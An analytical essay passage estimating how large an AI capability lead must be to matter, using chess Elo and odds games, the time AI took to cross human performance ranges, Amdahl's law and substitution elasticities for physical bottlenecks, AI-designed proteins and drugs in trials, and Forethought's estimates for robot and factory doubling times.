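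Culture may also explain the success of the Spanish conquistadors, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example of a small lead being enough. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Spanish ships, steel and horses contributed, but so did smallpox, which struck the city in 1520 and killed much of its population. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs made up most of the besieging army. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler in 1532, just as a civil war was ending. Without such help, Spanish expeditions could fail completely. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico alive. A group with a modest lead can evidently achieve a great deal by exploiting other people's divisions, but we can't tell how much of the Spanish success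 came from the lead itself.

### How long AI takes to cross the human range

The size of the step also depends on how much of the scale of ability people occupy. Yudkowsky has argued that AI might cross the gap between an average person and Einstein almost overnight, because that gap is trivial compared with the one between a mouse and a chimpanzee. In his *Superintelligence FAQ*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this with an AI that gains two points of intelligence a year. On an intuitive scale, he gave a dull person 60 points and Einstein 200, so the AI would take 70 years to get from one to the other. On a scale based on evolution, he gave them 90 and 100, so it would take five years. He reasoned that evolution took about 50 million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees and five million to get from there to humans, while Einstein was a product of ordinary variation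 within one species.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has timed how long AI took to cross the range of human performance in various tasks, and most crossings were slow. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program played like a human beginner in 1957, but no program overtook the highest human rating until 2006. The 1957 figure comes from a chart that gives no sources, but even with a ten-year error, the crossing would have taken about four decades. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that Go took more than 30 years. The table adds results from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), about a video game, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range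 in ImageNet* (2020), about naming the objects in photographs.

| Task | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best human | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than the best human | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best human | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

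If AI takes a long time to cross the range of human ability, the range is wide, progress through it is difficult, or both. Either makes a level far above people look further off. The AI Futures Project, for example, places ASI above the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. At a constant pace, if AI takes one year to go from the median professional to the best human, it will need two more years to become an ASI, or another 40 if it takes 20.

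The assumption of a steady pace roughly held in chess. The best programs gained about 43 rating points a year until they passed humans in 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020, so reaching the human level doesn't seem to have slowed their progress.

On his blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander reconsidered the claim because of Grace's data. He looked at several explanations for why AI crossed the human range slowly. One, from Grace, is that harmful mutations cause much of the variation between people. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but this doesn't show how hard the machine would be to improve. Another is that AI may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall performance stays within the human range for a long time.

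He was shocked by the explanation that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are large, but he thought it fitted the data very well. On his imagined scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a dull person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If so, AI would spend most of its development within the human range. But evolution would also have raised intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that a general AI might be easy to improve by adding more of the same ingredients. A wide human range therefore makes the step look larger, but doesn't necessarily make it harder.

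Readers of his post suggested a simpler explanation, that people compare themselves with machines only where both have a chance. Nobody holds human-versus-computer contests in long division, for example. Tasks on which people vary widely stay competitive for longer, so they are overrepresented in the data. This seems right, so the games in the table probably exaggerate how long a typical crossing takes.

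Recent crossings of the human range have been faster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below them to their level or above in one to two years. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science created in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model at the time scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. However, these comparisons cover only the upper part of the human range and only tasks with clear answers. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that robots succeed at just 12% of real household tasks.

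General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people, from average people to top performers, on the same scale as AI models. On technical and scientific tests, the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the subject in 2025. The lab forecasts that they will reach the top human performers in October 2027. Average people score 0.55, experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53, so top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average people. This is evidence against the view that the range of human ability is tiny, although most of the groups have only two to four test results each.

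The lab's follow-up, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), scores skills separately and finds that models have passed every human group on science questions, which largely reward broad recall. On long practical tasks done by computer, models were only reaching the level of skilled generalists in August 2026. On abstract puzzles, it projects that they will match experts by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028. These dates are uncertain because only 6% of the possible test scores exist, and four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups differently.

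The crossings are faster partly because the inputs are growing faster. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for decades, according to the computer scientist Edward Felten on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. At that rate, it grew about ten-billion-fold over the 49 years of the chess crossing. Effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, so it would grow about 100,000-fold in the five years from average people to top performers. The newer crossing takes about a tenth of the time but half as many orders of magnitude of growth, five instead of ten.

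This comparison is rough because the chess figure leaves out improvements in software and the two crossings start from different levels. Even so, the human range looks expensive to cross, and progress through it would probably slow if companies increased their spending more slowly.

### What a lead is worth in chess

Chess players have an unusually good measure of ability, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

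*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

In chess, a lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%. In 2020 the best engine was rated 3,558, and the highest rating any human had reached was 2,882. With that 676-point lead, the engine's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−676/400)), or about 98%. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the figure at 98.8%. Engines and people mostly play in separate pools, so these numbers are approximate.

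Despite this dominance, the 2020 engine would not have met the AI Futures Project's standard for superintelligence, which requires a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over professionals. If we take professional level as 2,200, the figure AI Impacts quotes, the best human is 682 points above it, so an engine would need a rating of about 4,250. The 2020 engine was only halfway from the best human's rating to that level. A lead can therefore decide a contest long before it is large enough to meet a formal definition of superintelligence.

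Felten used chess to argue that intelligence has diminishing returns. Computer chess ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing better machines works the same way, then the rate at which intelligence *I* improves is proportional to log *I*, and intelligence after time *T* grows roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds this plausible but says that nobody can know for sure.

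Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, reports that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of hardware. At that rate, an engine level with the best human would need 11 to 23 doublings, or about 2,500 to 6 million times as much computing power, to gain a 676-point lead from hardware alone. The range is this wide because the gain per doubling is uncertain by a factor of two.

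Returns to hardware diminish even when measured by the odds of winning instead of Elo points. This answers one objection to Felten, which is that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so doubling them takes about 120 points. That requires four times the hardware if each doubling of hardware adds 60 points, and 16 times if it adds 30.

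Brains may do better than that. Grace very roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points to a person's chess rating. Brain size varies by about 10% between people, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about one-third with intelligence, so this would correspond to about two standard deviations of intelligence, which she takes to be worth 300 points in chess. The weakest part of the estimate is treating the correlation as cause and effect. Yudkowsky notes that better childhood nutrition, for example, could produce both larger brains and higher test scores. The estimate does show that Felten's conclusion depends on AI scaling like a chess program, and a more general system might not.

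Handicap games also measure a lead in ability, by how much material it can make up for. The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero has a network trained to play games that it starts without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the network worked well in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, in which it played without a knight. In fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a version without a rook won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

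Even with larger handicaps, people can struggle to beat an engine in fast games. In a challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the engine gave up its queen for only a knight. Players had three minutes each, and later an extra second per move. Several grandmasters failed to win the prize before Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2,700, recovered from a losing first day to beat the engine 20–14.

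More time to think helps human players a great deal. At the Jerusalem tournament, they had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while the engine kept playing fast. Playing without a rook, the engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of only 2,166. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who ran the engine on his home computers, estimates that at this pace a player rated about 2,400 would break even against an engine without a rook, and one rated about 2,600 would break even against an engine without a knight. By the Elo formula, the top grandmasters who scored about 25% in the fast games would score about 86% with the longer time. So when the best players have time to think, the engine's lead is worth less than a rook, though it is large enough to win nearly every game with equal pieces.

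The engine also relies on its opponents' mistakes. A player who is missing a rook normally loses against perfect play, however good that player is. A contributor to the chess forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) explains that the engine looks for the trickiest move instead of the strongest one. In the Jerusalem games, no one who started a rook ahead beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine. This kind of advantage might carry over to negotiation or war, but not to treating a tumour or developing a metal alloy, where there is no opponent to trick.

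Chess may also overstate the power of intelligence because its rules are complete. An engine can work out what a move leads to without making it, and can practise against itself millions of times. A chemist who thinks of a new compound still has to make it and see what it does. Engines might not have surpassed humans by so much, or so easily, if they had to wait for experiments.

In other respects, chess may understate how much greater ability can achieve. A player can't invent a stronger piece or add squares to the board, whereas engineers spend much of their time making tools that change what they can do next. Chess is also something people do unusually well. Sotala cites research showing that experts develop skill where feedback is quick and clear, as in chess and weather forecasting. In fields with poor feedback, such as clinical psychology and stockbroking, experienced people may be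 little better than beginners. AI could gain a larger lead in such fields if it learned more from the same evidence, but might gain almost none if the evidence contains little to learn.

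## How physical work limits the gain from more thinking

For someone who has to wait for experiments, such as a chemist, the gain from thinking faster depends on how much of the work is thinking.

Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and AI makes it *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

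Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run when only part of it improves. If thinking takes 90% of a project's time and physical work takes the rest, thinking 10 times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times faster, and thinking 1,000 times faster makes it 9.9 times faster. The limit is 10 times, because the physical work still takes 10% of the original time. If thinking takes 99% of the time, the limit is 100 times.

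An error of nine percentage points in *p* therefore changes the limit tenfold, and it can change the speed AI needs by even more. The table shows how much faster thinking must become for a project to finish in a tenth of the time.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up in thinking needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | No speed is enough |
| 91% | 91 times |
| 95% | 19 times |
| 99% | 11 times |

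Published values of *p* are rough guesses. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy estimates that AI could speed up about 90% of the work in pure mathematics and 30% in commercial aviation, which limits the overall speedup to 10 times and 1.4 times, respectively. A better aircraft design still needs prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests, regulators' approval, new production lines and retrained pilots.

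Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, considers a biomedical project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months, breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and ethics committees, legal departments and peer reviewers add further delays. The 5% leaves out other thinking, such as designing experiments, working out why they failed and analysing the results. If all the thinking together took half the project's time, faster thinking could make the project at most 2 times as fast, instead of 1.05 times.

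### How easily thinking can replace physical work

The formula treats the physical work as a fixed amount. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, the elasticity is the percentage by which people increase the thinking they do per experiment. If it is zero, they don't change the mix.

Suppose the number of experiments is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is below 1, more thinking keeps raising output, but the gains shrink so quickly that output never passes a ceiling. If the elasticity is 1 or above, more thinking can raise output without limit, though perhaps slowly.

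Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply this to the whole economy. Kording is a neuroscientist and Marinescu an economist. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers whatever people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual work. Total output is

*Y* = (*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

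Here *P* is the physical sector's output, *I* is the intelligence sector's output, and *τ* is the physical sector's weight. The elasticity is 1/(1 − *ρ*), so an elasticity below 1 makes *ρ* negative. As *I* grows without limit, *I*^*ρ* then shrinks to zero, and output *Y* approaches but can't exceed *τ*^(1/*ρ*) × *P*.

The next table starts with *P*, *I* and *Y* all equal to 1, uses Kording and Marinescu's weight of 0.2 for the physical sector, and increases only intelligence.

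| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the intelligence | Output with 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 154 | About 2 million |
| 1 | 6.3 | 251 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the equation becomes the speed-up formula, with thinking making up 80% of the work. The rows are similar after a tenfold increase in intelligence but differ greatly after a thousandfold increase. We can therefore learn little from early experience with AI about whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

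Kording and Marinescu use a baseline elasticity of 0.6. They acknowledge that nobody has measured it directly, so they borrow the figure for machines and labour in American manufacturing, treating machines as similar to the physical input and labour as similar to intelligence. The weight of 0.2 is only illustrative. They also try 0.1 and 0.35, which at the same elasticity would put the ceiling at 32 and 5. The elevenfold rise in output allowed by a weight of 0.2 would still be a very large change by the standard of the Industrial Revolution.

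Their evidence that the returns to intelligence reach a ceiling is indirect. Research productivity has been falling by 8 to 10% a year. Information technology added at most one percentage point to annual economic growth at its peak, and Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time. Most of this evidence is equally consistent with returns that decline gradually. Falling research productivity may mean only that the remaining ideas are harder to find, and early chatbots could do only a small part of most jobs.

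The ceiling also rises when physical capacity grows. American capital input, which includes machines and buildings, grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024. If *P* grew at that rate, the ceiling would double in about 21 years. A reader of Kording's *Intelligence saturation*, a plain-language version of the argument, objected that a lack of intelligence may be the main limit on robots today. If so, better AI would quickly increase *P*, and the table would understate AI's effect even if the elasticity were right.

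*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example of how much longer AI might take to do all physical work than all mental work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, walking and grasping, which people find easy, take far more computation than logic or mathematics. Bara assumes that replacing an hour of human physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of mental work. With computing power growing by 22% a year, AI could do all the mental work in his example after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. These dates depend almost entirely on the growth rate. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it does now, the waits would be one year and eight years.

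### Amodei's five limits and his estimate for biology

Amodei's essay has a more concrete account of what thinking has to wait for. Amodei lists five things that limit how much intelligence can achieve:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
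- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would respect them.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

He considers the first three the most important in biology, with human constraints also mattering once trials begin. Even so, he guesses that powerful AI could increase the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

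He starts from an estimate that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. Examples include genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks skill limits the number of such discoveries, because the same researchers often make several of them and many began as small projects that nobody thought promising. He also thinks many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

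The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because much of the delay came from waiting for evidence. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody demonstrated that they belonged to an immune system until 2007, and gene editing followed in 2012. Among other things, researchers needed enough virus DNA in databases to recognise the matching pieces in CRISPR. A smarter scientist might have looked for that evidence sooner, but could hardly have managed without it.

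Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments and instruments would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent if the main limit is waiting. A chain of five six-month experiments takes two and a half years, however clever the people running it. But a thousand such chains can run side by side, and Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries don't depend on each other. The speed-up formula describes how long a single chain takes, so it doesn't limit how many chains finish in a year.

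But a thousand chains need animals, equipment and technicians, so Amodei's higher figure depends on growth in what Kording and Marinescu call the physical sector. His tenfold figure needs less of this growth because it relies partly on choosing better projects.

Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and distinguishing such a small benefit from chance takes a large study. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks a very good drug could be approved in about a year. That would leave time for a few attempts within his 5-to-10-year timeframe.

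The vaccines were a favourable case, though, because so many people catch the disease during a pandemic that a trial can produce results in months. Trials take longer when a disease progresses slowly, even if the drug works well. Amodei accepts that this applies to ageing, and says scientists might double the human lifespan within his period without yet knowing that they had.

### Getting more from each experiment

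Better thinking can also reduce the physical work itself. If AI needs only one experiment for every *e* that people would have run, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*e* + *p*/*s*)

If a project's time is split evenly between thinking and experiments, making the thinking 1,000 times faster only about doubles the project's speed. If the AI also needs just a fifth as many experiments, the project goes about ten times faster. The extra gain comes from the quality of the thinking, so an AI well beyond expert level could be worth much more than a fast expert. Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares all expect some gain of this kind. Amodei suggests, for example, that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and so narrow down the second.

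How large *e* could be is unknown, and it probably differs a lot between fields. One way to raise it is to test many ideas at once. Manifold Bio, a company that develops drugs, announced a joint study with the chipmaker Nvidia that tested a million AI-designed proteins against 127 targets in a single experiment. It found proteins that attached to 68% of the targets (about 86). Testing at this scale also lowers the required level of AI, because a mediocre designer with a million attempts may do as well as a brilliant one with ten.

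Simulation could replace some experiments, but so far the best simulations have depended on large amounts of earlier laboratory work. Duraisamy's example is AlphaFold, whose developers describe its protein structures as the equivalent of a billion years of PhD work. He roughly estimates that producing its training data had already taken people 100,000 PhD-years. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, purely computational tests of protein models are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether a better score makes a model more useful in practice.

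Simulating patients is harder still. The chemist Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2013, said there are good computer models for atoms, electrons and proteins but not for people, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). He also said he would not be surprised if the results of final-stage trials became predictable within five years.

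Some companies already sell such predictions. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that a simulated trial can take a month or less, while real ones take years. In July 2026, the Danish company BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were right. For example, it correctly predicted that Novartis's muscular dystrophy drug would fail, but wrongly predicted that Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen would succeed. Coin tosses would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence.

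If such forecasts became reliable, they would save time and reduce the number of failed trials. Regulators approve only about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials, so perfect forecasts could yield up to eight times as many approvals from the same number of candidates. The trial work per approval would fall by less than eightfold, because most failing drugs drop out before the largest and most expensive trial. Unless regulators accepted the simulation as proof, each successful drug would still have to go through trials at the usual pace.

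### Proteins, AI scientists and automated laboratories

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, which scientists usually do with specialised biology models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the models do this with reasoning and ordinary code. The laboratory company Onava then made the proteins and tested whether they attached to their target molecules. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the proteins attached to five targets.

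| What GPT-6.2 designed | Proteins tested | Proteins that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of new small proteins, for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| Sequences for three new protein shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |
| New sequences for known proteins that bind MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
| New sequences for known proteins that bind VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| New sequences for known proteins that bind PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
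| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New versions of fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The model mostly did best where earlier research had already found a protein that worked. For the new small proteins, it supplied the shapes, while a specialised model proposed the sequences of chemical building blocks and other models helped choose which candidates to make. Of the 35 new proteins that bound to their targets, 18 were for one target and only one was for another. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher success rates, though OpenAI notes that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and how they define binding.

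These counts show why a better designer may save little time at this stage, though they don't measure how much time AI saved. If a laboratory tests 322 designs side by side, raising the success rate from 11% to 100% cuts the number of proteins it has to make by a factor of nine, but the round of tests takes as long as before. Better designs save time only when they avoid a second round, as they might for the target with a single hit. Binding is also an early step, and a protein that binds may still have no useful effect or may harm the patient.

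AI systems also plan research. Blekhman describes two such systems, both covered in papers that *Nature* published in 2026. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that generates hypotheses, proposes experiments and analyses data. Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Both did in hours what would take a research team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data.

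People still had to do the laboratory work. A reader of Blekhman's article pointed out that the researchers changed the experiment Robin had proposed, replacing the specified retinal cells and material with a standard cell line and beads, which were quicker to get. The same reader worried that if AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, its ranking will increasingly determine which ideas anyone tries. The reader suggested testing a few low-ranked ideas alongside the top ones and comparing how often they work. With little extra testing, this would show how much of *e* is due to the AI's judgment, because a ranking that saves experiments should put the ideas that work near the top.

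Laboratories can also get faster without better AI. Capable, a San Francisco startup, announced that its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, got approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, and that universities and funders should do the same.

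He is right about where the speed came from, but the example also shows that much of the delay in ordinary laboratories comes from queues and permissions rather than biology, and money and planning can reduce it. As that delay shrinks, thinking takes up a larger share of the project. Suppose a project takes 10 days of thinking and 90 days of laboratory work. Instant thinking would make it only 1.1 times faster. If the laboratory work took just one day, instant thinking would make the project 11 times faster. Faster laboratories therefore make faster AI more valuable, and estimates of *p* from today's laboratories may soon be out of date.

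### AI-discovered drugs in trials

The best-documented case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says AI discovered the drug's target protein and designed the molecule. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that going from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing took 18 months, instead of the three to four years traditional methods would have needed. In a mid-stage trial with 71 patients, lung function improved more at higher doses.

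The final-stage trial began in 2026 and will involve 320 patients at 47 sites in China, City News Service reports. Each patient will be treated for 52 weeks, but the study will probably run until the end of 2029. Recruiting patients and following them up presumably accounts for most of the extra time. More sites might shorten recruitment, but greater intelligence can't shorten the year of treatment if the trial is meant to measure how much lung function patients lose in a year.

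AI saved 18 to 30 months at the start of this project. Drug development can take up to 15 years (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Over 15 years, that is a saving of 10 to 17%, which makes the whole process 1.1 to 1.2 times faster. Even if discovery had taken no time, the process would have been less than 1.4 times faster.

AI could help more by choosing drugs that succeed, but the evidence on this is mixed. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's figures for the length and pass rate of each trial phase. City News Service reports success rates for AI-discovered drugs from a 2024 analysis, and PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* has a newer figure for the second phase.

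| Phase | Typical length | All drugs that advance | AI-discovered drugs that advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mainly safety | Several months | About 70% | 80–90% |
| 2, first signs of benefit | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 40–45% |
| 3, large-scale proof | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | Too few results |

The advantage in phase 1 suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that people can take safely. Whether AI drugs also do better in phase 2 depends on the comparison. The 2024 analysis described their 40% success rate as about the same as that of traditional drugs, while PYMNTS compares a 45% rate with an industry average of 29%. Both AI figures come from small numbers of drugs. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have completed late-stage trials.

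No AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverers used physics simulations as well as machine learning. Other candidates have failed, including a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial.

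The lack of approvals is weak evidence about what a smarter AI could do, because developers used much less capable systems years ago to choose the drugs that are now in late trials. Even if the models of 2026 choose much better drugs, phase 3 trials will probably not confirm it until the 2030s. Investment patterns may also explain part of the delay. KSL cites a finding by the consulting firm McKinsey that investment in AI drug discovery is concentrated on designing molecules, where the technology works best, while the industry's major bottlenecks are in showing that a drug works.

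### Why mathematics has moved faster

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (December 2025) reported that major AI advances had come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work. The gap has since become more obvious. In 2026, Mowshowitz reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while OpenAI's main laboratory result for its protein designs was that some of them bound to their targets. A theorem is established once a computer has checked its proof, but after a successful binding test, a drug developer still has to complete animal studies, three phases of human trials and a regulator's review.

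Duraisamy guessed that AI could speed up 90% of mathematical work. If the other 10% takes as long as before, the work as a whole can get at most 10 times faster. He also warned that these shares could change once AI crossed some threshold, and proof checking is a good example. When people had to read every proof, checking was part of the work that AI couldn't speed up. Now AI can write proofs in a form that a computer checks, so that part is smaller and the limit is higher. If that part shrank from 10% to 1% of the original work, the limit would rise from 10 times faster to 100 times faster.

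We can't use the difference between the two fields to measure exactly how much physical work slows progress, because AI may simply be better at mathematics. Companies can train models on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, and Duraisamy expects AI to do best where such feedback is clear and easy to get. Biology offers much less of it. Slow experiments therefore hold AI back both while it is learning to do the work and whenever it has to find out whether an idea was right.

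## Engineering estimates for particular technologies

The contrast between mathematics and biology suggests that the required level depends heavily on what the AI is trying to produce, so it makes sense to estimate it one technology at a time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes doing so in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
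2. Fix some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. One might assume that each can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100, a common AI chip.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI thinks almost nobody tries to work out how hard particular technologies are to develop. Forecasts of sudden technological change combine two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. Researchers have studied this claim with data, and Epoch AI finds it quite plausible. The second claim, that a large number of such AIs could then build things like molecular machines within a few years, depends on how hard each technology is to develop.

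Economists forecast how AI would affect GDP, but those forecasts don't show when anyone could build a particular weapon or upload a brain. Exploratory engineering, the design of future technologies from known physics, comes closest to providing such estimates. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, argued that humanity could within decades launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Such studies seldom estimate how much sooner large numbers of AIs would achieve the same result. Epoch AI could think of only one public study that does, Damon Binder's work on solar power.

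Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain by citing past successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases because they worked. They also support the method only in part. Both men showed that known physics allowed the technology, but nobody could have predicted from their calculations how long it would take to arrive, which is the kind of estimate the third step requires.

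A harder objection is that nobody can model a mind much smarter than their own. Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that each match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If these AIs could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter ones should be able to as well. This seems right as long as the smarter AIs are as numerous and as well equipped, though they might cost more to run.

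If the billion experts would succeed, the required level is no higher than expert level. If they would fail, we learn only that the required level is higher, not how much higher or whether any AI could succeed.

### Robots and factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect manufacturing to change in three stages. At first AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually very small machines take over manufacturing, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

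In the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would use the data to advise each worker and reorganise whole factories.

| Source of the gain | Reasoning | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | About 2 times |
| Better-run firms | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | About 3 times |
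| More workers | People who lose office jobs to AI move to physical work | About 2 times |
| All three | The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down | About 10 times |

Multiplying the three factors assumes they are independent, and they probably aren't. Top firms presumably owe part of their lead to better workers and machines, and twice as many workers would need more machines. If the true factors were 1.5, 2 and 1.3, output would rise about fourfold. The gain also happens only once. A competent AI manager could achieve much of it, and even a brilliant one would soon be limited by what human bodies can do.

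The important number in the second stage is the doubling time of robots and factories. In one of its two estimates, Forethought treats American manufacturing as a single factory that makes more factories. In 2022, American manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value, so it would need about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Forethought guesses that AI control might cut this time by a factor of 2 to 4, for a doubling time of a year or less.

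The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times the hours, and Forethought assumes that good direction doubles its hourly output, so its work is worth $240,000 a year and covers its cost in five months. But if robots multiplied that fast, their work would have to cover the cost of new factories within months instead of over a decade, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then assumes that half the cost of building a robot is for human thinking, which AI would do almost for free, and this lowers the estimate to about a year.

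The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use today's prices and both include a guess that AI direction at least doubles productivity. Without that guess, the first method gives two years. Forethought is also not entirely settled on the figure, since it concludes in its appendix that the first doublings would probably take on the order of a few years.

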